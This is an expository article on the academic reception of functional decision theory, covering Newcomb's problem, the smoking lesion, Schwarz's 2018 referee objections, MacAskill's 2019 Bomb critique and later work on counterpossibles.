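# How academic philosophers received functional decision theory

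## Functional decision theory and the two papers of 2017

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in two papers in 2017. A philosophy journal rejected the main paper, but the *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version of the other in 2020. Few academic philosophers, if any, are known to have adopted FDT.

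MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, became interested in decision theory through that work. Computer programs are easier to copy than human brains, and their behaviour is often easier to predict. In the main paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) therefore expected AI systems to often face situations where the outcome depends on someone's forecast of what the system will do, or on what another copy of it does. They thought the two standard theories of rational choice handle such situations badly, and wanted a formal alternative.

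Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had proposed a "timeless decision theory" in 2009. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong the same year. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected value, as judged before she has observed anything. A policy is a rule specifying what to do for each observation she might make. MIRI described FDT as the successor to Yudkowsky's theory and a generalisation of Dai's, with fewer philosophical commitments than UDT, in *New paper*, a post announcing the shorter of the two 2017 papers.

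Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, drafted the long paper first. According to *New paper*, MIRI's later post about it, they shortened it over several rounds of comments from philosophers, and Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein made *Cheating Death in Damascus* out of material cut from the early drafts. The Damascus draft came out in March 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares posted the long paper to the preprint server arXiv in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018.

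### One box or two

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B.

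Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, counting the act itself as evidence about the world. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that box B is empty, so its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only box B and usually gets $1,000,000.

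Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Her choice cannot affect the contents of box B, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same whatever she does. Taking only box B has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so an agent who follows CDT takes both. The predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so she gets only $1,000. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that she did nothing wrong, since the predictor had set out to reward irrational people.

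Yudkowsky and Soares name their three agents Eve (EDT), Carl (CDT) and Fiona (FDT). Fiona takes one box. She calculates the same figures as Eve, $990,000 for one box against $11,000 for two, but from a different supposition. She regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that anyone who computes the function gets the same output. The predictor foresaw her choice by working through an accurate model of how she decides. So when she imagines her function returning "two boxes", she also imagines the predictor's model returning "two boxes" and box B probably being empty.

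The authors call the relation between Fiona and the predictor *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two physical systems that compute the same function, so that supposing a different output for one changes both. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure what the other shows, and it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. The calculators' colours do not depend on each other in this way, even if both happen to be pink, because if one had been green the other would still be pink. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Fiona can therefore take one box without believing that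 anything travels back in time.

### The smoking lesion

FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

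Eve refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Apart from the labels, her probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the reasoning that leads her to take one box also leads her not to smoke. Carl smokes for the same reason he takes both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent must either take two boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. Fiona takes one box but smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so when she imagines her decision function giving a different answer, her chance of having the lesion does not change.

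Yudkowsky had argued earlier that the two problems differ. In his example, Carl can bind himself to take only one box before the predictor makes its prediction, and can bind himself never to smoke before any cancer has spread. Carl makes the first commitment because it raises his chance of getting a million, but declines the second because it does nothing for his health.

The authors nevertheless call the smoking lesion "badly confused". For the case to count against EDT, Eve has to be ignorant of her own desires. If she noticed a craving, it would already be evidence of the lesion, and her act would add no more (philosophers call this the "tickle defence" of EDT). And if everyone around Eve followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. The authors keep the case for its historical importance and offer others against EDT. In one, Eve must choose between $1 and $100,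 with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip her choice and leave her with a $1,000 hospital bill. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so if she follows EDT she takes the $1. The example depends on that near-certainty, and a defender of EDT may well ask why Eve has it.

### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories as three versions of one instruction:

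```
EDT(P, x)     =  argmax over a of  E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )
CDT(P, G, x)  =  argmax over a of  E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
FDT(P, G, x)  =  argmax over a of  E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

*a* stands for any act open to the agent, and "argmax" means the act that makes the expression after it largest. *P* is the agent's set of probabilities, *x* is what she has observed, *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The vertical bar means "given". ACT and OBS are variables for her act and her observation.

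EDT needs only *P*. CDT and FDT also need *G*, a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, and the operation "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The operation do(ACT = one box) sets that variable directly, recomputes everything the arrows lead to from it, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from his act to the prediction, so the prediction doesn't change. Fiona's graph has an extra variable for the output of her own decision function, with arrows to her act and to the prediction, and she sets this variable instead. The FDT inside the brackets is the name of this variable in Fiona's model. The underlining of the inputs *P*, *G* and *x* in that name distinguishes it from the FDT(P, G, x) on the left, which is the act she chooses. When the only things correlated with an act are its effects, all three formulas pick the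 same act.

The lines also differ in that the condition OBS = *x* appears in the first two but not the third. Eve and Carl respond to an observation by revising their probabilities, while Fiona responds by changing which variable she sets. When she observes *x*, she sets the output of her function for that observation. In the authors' preferred version of FDT, she chooses a whole policy at once, though they believe this matters only in some problems with several agents.

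### When both boxes are transparent

The missing condition produces FDT's strangest advice. In a variant due to Gary Drescher, box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it if and only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 behind. If Eve and Carl see the million, they now both take everything, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor knows they would, so they almost never see box B full.

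Fiona sees the million in box B, takes that box and leaves the $1,000. She compares two outputs that her function might give on the input "full". If the output is "one box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% Fiona finds it empty and takes the $1,000 from box A, for an expected $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", she gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs and $1,000 otherwise, for an expected $11,000. She still counts the cases in which the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which she would probably not be looking at a million dollars. On MIRI's account, timeless decision theory went wrong here by conditioning on observations.

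Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the advice looks odd, and they defend it with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, neither Eve nor Carl would see any reason to pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them to die. Fiona would pay, and she lives. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, yet many people feel that one should pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, and mention that cheating a rescuer has moral overtones. But if refusing to pay seems wrong because it breaks a promise, the case gives little support for taking only one of the transparent boxes.

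They also point out that if Eve and Carl knew about the transparent boxes in advance, both would bind themselves to take only one box, and Eve would pay for a blindfold. An agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold. Joyce and Simon Burgess, who defend CDT, accept that it is inconsistent over time in this way but do not consider this a fault. Much of the later argument over FDT depends on this disagreement.

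### What the authors claimed and what they left open

Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim was that FDT earns more utility than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than both in Parfit's desert. No theory could win in every problem, because a mind reader might give a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT. They therefore limited the claim to what they called fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem and not on the theory she holds. They reported that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

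They defined "fair" only informally, and they gave an example of the trouble themselves. In a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona loses every time. Without a definition that deals with such games, the claim rests on a set of cases they picked. A separate, long dispute developed over whether utility earned is even the right measure.

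They also acknowledged a gap in the theory. A function has only one output for a given input, so if Fiona's function returns "one box", asking what would happen if it returned "two boxes" means supposing something impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible. MIRI compared reasoning about such conditionals to imagining how the world would look under different assumptions about which number is largest in {1, 2, 3}. The FDT formula avoids the difficulty by taking the graph *G* as given, but nobody had a general method for drawing that graph. The authors called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT and the theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

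They also called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, arguing that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison is limited, because a mathematician with an open conjecture does not know which answer is impossible, whereas Fiona is almost certain that she takes one box and still has to work out what would happen if she took two. MIRI conceded something close to this in a note to its announcement, which said that a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved conjectures does not give an agent a way to calculate expected utilities in inconsistent scenarios.

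### Where philosophers stood

The audience for these papers leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophy faculty by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one, according to the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* Of 217 philosophy undergraduates, 40 favoured one box and 35 favoured two.

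PhilPapers repeated its survey in 2020 with a broader group. Of 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer. Among the other 1,071, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 39% for two boxes and 31% for one, with the rest undecided or holding some other view. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary that breaks the answers down by field, reports a much wider margin among the 48 decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. That is a small group, but a journal would be likely to choose a referee for a decision theory paper from it.

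The survey did not ask about FDT, and votes for one box don't show support for it, since EDT also recommends one box. The transparent version would be a better test. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, found when teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates that few of his one-boxers reasoned along EDT's lines. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their argument also favoured taking one box when both are transparent. At least one professional philosopher, Preston Greene, has reached the same verdict by a different route. He proposed judging decision theories by how well they bring about what is of ultimate value, and a review of *Newcomb's Problem* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that this approach, applied to an agent's dispositions to choose, also leads to leaving the visible $1,000 behind.

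## 2018: a journal rejects the paper and its referee explains why

In December 2018 Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, published *On Functional Decision Theory*, which set out his objections to the main FDT paper. He had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that he did not name. He said that the authors had already revised it once, and that he had recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected it because serious problems remained after the first revision, a decision he thought understandable. He normally keeps his reports private, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance within it.

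Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so a rejection alone is weak evidence about a paper's quality. Schwarz thought the authors could probably have published this one after a few more rounds of revision. He blamed a presentation that was less clear and accurate than it could have been, and denied that their being outsiders had counted against them. David Mathers, who has a doctorate in philosophy, thought that even getting Schwarz's recommendation was an exceptional achievement for authors with no formal training in the subject. He had never heard of a non-academic publishing in a good philosophy journal without an academic co-author. However, the recommendation came from one referee, and the editors did not follow it.

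The text Schwarz refereed differed slightly from the arXiv version. He quotes a sentence in which fair problems depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", while the arXiv sentence mentions only her behaviour. Other passages he quotes match word for word, so the arXiv version is a good but imperfect way to check his complaints.

Schwarz separated his reasons for thinking FDT false from his reasons for not recommending publication. He wrote that the arguments in published papers rarely convince him, so his disagreement was not a reason to reject this one.

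### Blackmail

Suppose a man has a secret that would ruin him, and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. Under FDT he should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the man already faces the demand and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz added that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so a demand may still reach someone who would refuse it. He also added that the man is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot protect him later.

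Whether FDT really recommends refusing depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Say that ruin costs $100,000, and that the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser with probability *e* and rightly targets a payer with probability 1 − *e*. The two policies then have these expected losses:

```
refuse:  e × $100,000
pay:     (1 − e) × $1
```

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer's error rate, *e*, is below 1 in 100,001. If she errs once in a thousand cases, refusers lose $100 on average and payers about $1, so FDT recommends paying. If she errs once in a million, refusers lose 10 cents on average and payers still lose about $1, so FDT recommends refusing.

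A commenter called James raised this point under the post in 2022 and listed it among the post's "major mistakes". Schwarz granted that FDT may recommend paying the $1, but said it still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. His objection still applies in those cases. If the error rate is one in a million, a man who follows FDT and has already received the demand loses $100,000 to avoid paying $1.

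Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in their own blackmail case, where ruin costs $1,000,000, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and anyone who would pay always receives the demand. If the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses, even with the letter in front of her and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%. Both sides therefore agree about what FDT recommends but disagree about whether it is absurd. Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

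Some of the theory's supporters argued that the case is logically impossible because nobody would blackmail a person who is sure to refuse. In the LessWrong thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, another commenter replied that a blackmailer can misjudge her victim, and that the FDT paper recommends refusing an imperfect predictor. The supporters' objection works only if the predictor is perfect, which Schwarz had ruled out.

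A user called dxu gave the best-known reply in that thread. Suppose a superintelligence pays you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The payment depends on how you would have played, even though no game takes place. Dxu argued that, similarly, a man who seems to face blackmail may be only the hypothetical man whose reaction the blackmailer is working out. If he refuses, dxu reasoned, he is very likely hypothetical, and his refusal spares the real man a demand. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

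Another participant in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* noted that a blackmailer might judge a man by his nervous body language, which would hardly create a second conscious mind. If her prediction involved a conscious copy, the copy's refusal would cause her to leave the real man alone, so CDT could recommend refusing too, provided the copy cared about the real man. dxu had allowed that the hypothetical man might not exist, but then the victim has to doubt his own existence, which is much harder to accept than doubting whether he is a simulation.

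Schwarz conceded that being a person who resists blackmail has some advantage. He wrote that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But he proposed getting the same benefit by changing what a CDT agent wants. A man with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so he refuses under CDT as well.

Schwarz treats the prisoner's dilemma with a twin in the same way. A prisoner and her clone must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both confess, they get five each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish prisoner is better off confessing whatever her clone does. If she minds her clone's years as much as her own, she has reason to stay silent, because that reduces their total from ten years to two if the clone is silent and makes no difference if the clone confesses.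 James objected that this blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. The change of goals explains how cooperative people could have evolved without following FDT, but a selfish prisoner still needs advice, and Schwarz advises her to confess.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's second case, which is more specific to FDT, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that his father would have had none. So under FDT the man should have children and be miserable, while a follower of CDT with the same father would stay childless and be happier.

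The size of that chance matters too. Suppose he values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 90 and never existing at 0, and that he would certainly exist if FDT recommended having children. FDT then recommends having them only if recommending against it would have given him more than a 10% chance of never being born.

Commenters under Schwarz's post argued that the story contradicts itself. The father would have had the same reason to have children only if his own father had followed FDT, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that the man needs only a reason to believe the story about his father. One ancestor who had children because of a mistaken belief about his own father would also be enough to end the regress, and everyone after him could be right.

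In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1*, the LessWrong writer Heighn called the problem unfair because the follower of CDT owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. If each man's father had shared his son's theory, the follower of FDT would live miserably and the follower of CDT would never have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar correction for the game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona. They would judge Carl by his results in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. They admit they know of no general way to convert one problem into the other.

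Heighn's correction also changes the question. In Schwarz's version, both men already exist, the same choice would give either man the same life, and the man who follows CDT chooses the better life. Heighn's version takes into account the possibility that a man who is deliberating was never born. Someone who rejects FDT's advice about transparent boxes will reject this step for the same reason.

Schwarz later proposed a simpler case, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge and describes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty otherwise. Everyone should now take both boxes. Those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take two get $1,001,000.

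Yudkowsky and Soares had set such cases aside as unfair. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since each demon rewards a disposition. But the prediction in Newcomb's problem concerns the choice the agent is about to make, while the prediction in Newcomb's Revenge concerns a choice she may never face. A defender of CDT will reply that her present choice cannot cause the box to be filled in either problem.

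### The referee's report

Schwarz expected a publishable paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard.

The referee complained that the paper kept changing what an FDT agent is meant to suppose. Sometimes she supposes that she takes one box, and sometimes that her decision function outputs "one box". The difference matters if she is looking at an ordinary box that is empty. On the natural reading of "if she took only that box", she would get nothing. But if FDT recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have filled it. An agent who supposes the act itself is following CDT as Gibbard, Harper and Joyce understand it, with an unusual view of what would happen, and the paper would need an argument for that view.

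The blackmail case rules out the first reading anyway, on which FDT supposes that the agent performs an act. Supposing that a man refuses a demand means supposing that he has received one, but FDT favours refusing because of scenarios in which no demand arrives. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop the claims about acts and speak only of the function's output, which would not change any of FDT's recommendations. The arXiv version still defines expected utility for all three theories by supposing that the agent performs the act, and then gives a formula for FDT that supposes an output.

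A more technical complaint concerned Yudkowsky and Soares's use of a theorem by Joyce. Decision theorists often defend their formulas with a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. One such condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The theorem supports the formula without relying on intuitions about odd cases. Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers several kinds of supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that it applies to FDT as well as to CDT.

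Schwarz doubted this. Joyce's theorem requires that an agent who supposes an act becomes certain of that act and still has coherent probabilities. When an FDT agent supposes that her function outputs "refuse", she thinks she will probably get no demand and so have nothing to refuse. She is therefore not certain that she refuses, and the first requirement fails. The second is doubtful because what she supposes is usually a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz did not insist on a theorem for FDT, but he objected to the paper's claim to have one. The arXiv version supports that claim by quoting Joyce on what CDT and EDT have in common, without checking whether FDT meets his conditions.

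He also found two precedents missing from the paper, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the theory in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier held that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and that acting on that disposition is then rational too. In the abstract of *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher says that Gauthier's version has important problems and that his own is better. He argues that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to choose between his theory and CDT, and defends his own as better suited to the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. The defence of FDT rests instead on how much utility its followers get.

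Schwarz later added Christopher Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory" to this family. In Meacham's theory, which is close to UDT, an agent acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, judging by her initial probabilities. In Edward McClennen's related theory of "resolute choice", an agent makes a plan and keeps to it, even when she would choose differently if deciding afresh.

Schwarz's own position on this issue is closer to FDT than his review suggests. He has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to bind herself, and he agrees that she should bind herself to taking one box if she hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction. But he says she is then carrying out a plan and no longer deciding anything.

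In the arXiv version, Yudkowsky and Soares mention Meacham and a 1994 article by Gauthier in one sentence about similar ideas. They do not mention Fisher, McClennen or *Morals by Agreement*, and they don't explain how FDT differs from any of these theories. One difference is that a disposition belongs to a single agent, while FDT considers a function's output wherever anything computes it. The Procreation case depends on this difference. The omission also let them pass over an old objection that someone can reward a disposition without making the acts that result from it any more reasonable. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes this objection to an "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology" that it attributes to Yudkowsky.

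Finally, Schwarz found the criticism of CDT and EDT unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent who is certain she will take $1 must take it, even if she could have $100. Taking the $100 then has probability zero, and they assume she cannot assign it an expected value. Schwarz replied that many philosophers allow probabilities conditional on such events, and that an undefined value would not make the $1 better anyway. The claim is still in the arXiv version, where they stipulate that EDT ignores acts with probability zero. But in their own criticism of the smoking lesion, they concede much of his complaint about medical cases.

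They also accuse causal decision theorists of imagining that the agent's act changes while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. A causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision function outputs "one box", and the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms involve no impossible suppositions. The charge has more force against the paper's graphs, where changing the act leaves the agent's predisposition unchanged, but that makes it at most an objection to one formulation of CDT.

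### Supposing the impossible

Of Schwarz's complaints, later work has done most to answer the one about counterpossibles. He wrote that there is no good model for supposing that a function returns something other than what it returns. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive an absurdity. But proof by contradiction wouldn't help Fiona, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. She could conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, and also that it would hold a million dollars, or a round square.

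The graph Yudkowsky and Soares take as given rules this out. Schwarz also asked what happens to the function's other outputs. If supposing a different answer to one problem also changes the function's answers to others, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

To get around the difficulty, he suggested that the agent could suppose she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium whose latest references date from 2024, develops a similar idea. Kocurek describes himself as a causal decision theorist and accepts FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument.

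Kocurek starts from an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm". The solar system has eight planets. Eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there could have been nine. Likewise, the particular function that Fiona uses could not have had a different output, but she could have used a different function. If she supposes that she uses a different function, she needs no counterpossible, and Kocurek argues that FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion.

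The two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain she would have the same function even if its output were different. Few people know their own decision algorithm, so few could be certain of that. Kocurek allows exceptions, such as someone who has learned their algorithm through years of therapy, a decision theorist who is completely committed to one theory, or an artificial agent that can read its own source code. Yudkowsky and Soares had such artificial agents in mind, so the problem remains for them.

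They had also rejected a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They argued that the predictor studies the function she really has, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently than it does. Kocurek's reading avoids this in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can suppose that she had a different function all along and that the predictor studied that one. Twin cases are harder for it, because if two strangers happen to use the same function, supposing that one had used a different function gives no reason to suppose that the other had too. The possible reading may therefore lose the cooperation between distant copies that FDT was meant to secure, and Kocurek does not test it on such a case.

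For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities. Someone who supposes both A and not-A seems to give each a probability of 1, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's use of "not" from the theorist's. Some logicians doubt that "A or not-A" always holds. A theorist can describe such a logician as less than certain of that sentence, as the logician understands it, while the theorist's probabilities obey the usual rules. In the same way, an agent can suppose something impossible by interpreting the words so that they could be true, then ask what else would be true on that interpretation.

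If this works, FDT's suppositions need not be incoherent, which removes one of Schwarz's two objections to using Joyce's theorem, but Fiona would still lack a graph. Almost any sentence can be made true by reinterpreting its words, and Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable. He concludes that the problem can be solved but that the best solution remains an open question.

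## 2019 and 2020: MacAskill's critique and publication in the Journal of Philosophy

In 2019 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. Apart from Schwarz's review, academic decision theorists had published little about FDT, and MacAskill wanted to explain why they did not take it seriously. He focused on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, though he had also read a revised draft of the shorter paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He judged FDT's problems fatal to the theory in its current form.

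### The bomb

MacAskill's main objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He regards this as a constraint on any plausible decision theory.

FDT violates it in a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulated agent took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and if she took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person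 in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. The reason is clear if one compares the two policies as they stood before the prediction. Let *L* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars:

```
take Left:    10^-24 × L
take Right:   about $100
```

Someone who would take Left almost always finds it empty and pays nothing. Someone who would take Right almost always finds a bomb in Left and pays $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless *L* is more than $10^26, which is about a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If an agent dreads burning more than that, MacAskill can make Left the better policy again by making the predictor more accurate.

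But the agent can already see the bomb. She knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100, and how likely she was to end up in this position no longer seems relevant. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out leaving the visible $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and paying Parfit's driver after safely reaching the city. Several commenters cited the driver case as a reason to doubt the principle. One thought that accepting the principle amounted to assuming CDT, but EDT also satisfies it in these cases.

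*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, gives a later example without the promise that complicates Parfit's case. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes only those she expects to cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. She is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is valuable enough, FDT recommends cutting off the leg, even though the agent owes nobody anything and has already been awake for thirty years.

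Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, noticed that MacAskill's post does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would take it, and the predictor would predict Left. A real agent who finds a bomb in Left then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT allows her to take Right. The objection to FDT therefore requires the simulated agent to have seen a bomb as well.

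Dai thought that in that version the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she is selfish, she may reason that her choice matters only if she is real, and so take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai considered this a problem for advising humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for designing an AI. As with the blackmailer, the agent has reason to doubt that she is real only if the prediction involves a conscious copy.

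### Which probabilities should count?

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that taking Left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. Demski compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then complains that the bet was irrational. He wanted every decision problem to include a "construction", which specifies how agents are put into the situation, and he would judge agents by how well they handle the whole construction.

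Game theory makes this idea exact by representing a single-player problem as a tree of chance events and choices. UDT selects the plan with the highest expected value over the whole tree, while CDT requires the best continuation from the agent's current position. Demski conceded that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not presenting a simple setting like this, in which "fair" has a rigorous meaning. MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentions evaluation by the prior.

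MacAskill also had a counterexample to that standard. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his prior, he should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answered that the prior is for ranking policies, and a policy can take account of what the agent learns. "Choose whichever you turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado" even by the old probabilities. This answers the sandwich case but not Bomb, where the best policy by the prior still has the agent burn.

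The comparison with the gambler is also imperfect, because he had to bet before the dice fell, while the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski showed that FDT does best by one coherent standard, which he said was the point he most wanted to convey, but he did not show why an agent should use that standard after learning more. The best plan by that standard also depends on where the decision tree begins. If it begins after the agent has read the note, the best plan is to take Right. Demski's construction settles where the tree begins in textbook problems, but few real decisions come with such a construction.

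A MIRI employee who posts as Vaniver, and who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defended FDT with a bet. A good predictor offers to stake $2 against an agent's $1 on a fair coin, but will pay the agent for a win only if the predictor expects that the agent would have paid after losing. The agent calls heads and the coin lands tails. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent should keep her dollar. But people who would keep it are never paid when they win, so they gain nothing from such bets, while people who would pay gain 50 cents on average.

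The bet gives a good reason to be someone who pays. MacAskill can accept that, because he thinks a good disposition may lead to irrational acts, but he would still ask why that person should hand over the dollar now that the coin has landed. Paying a lost bet also has some of the moral overtones of paying Parfit's driver. Vaniver admitted that considering every possible branch, rather than only what one's choice affects, needs justification, and that the case for it had not been as compelling as he would like.

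Another commenter suspected that much of Bomb's force comes from how poorly people reason about tiny probabilities and terrible outcomes, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs about $100. FDT's advice sounds less shocking in this version, but the agent who follows it still pays a $1,000 fine she could have avoided for $100.

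### Predictors that do not run the agent's algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares motivated FDT partly by its success in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill argued that it fails to recommend one box in most versions of that problem, because a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She need not be very accurate either, since at the usual stakes EDT recommends one box as long as the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time. FDT would presumably treat nationality as a mere correlation, like the smoking lesion, and recommend both boxes. Yet MacAskill wrote that the intuition in favour of one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

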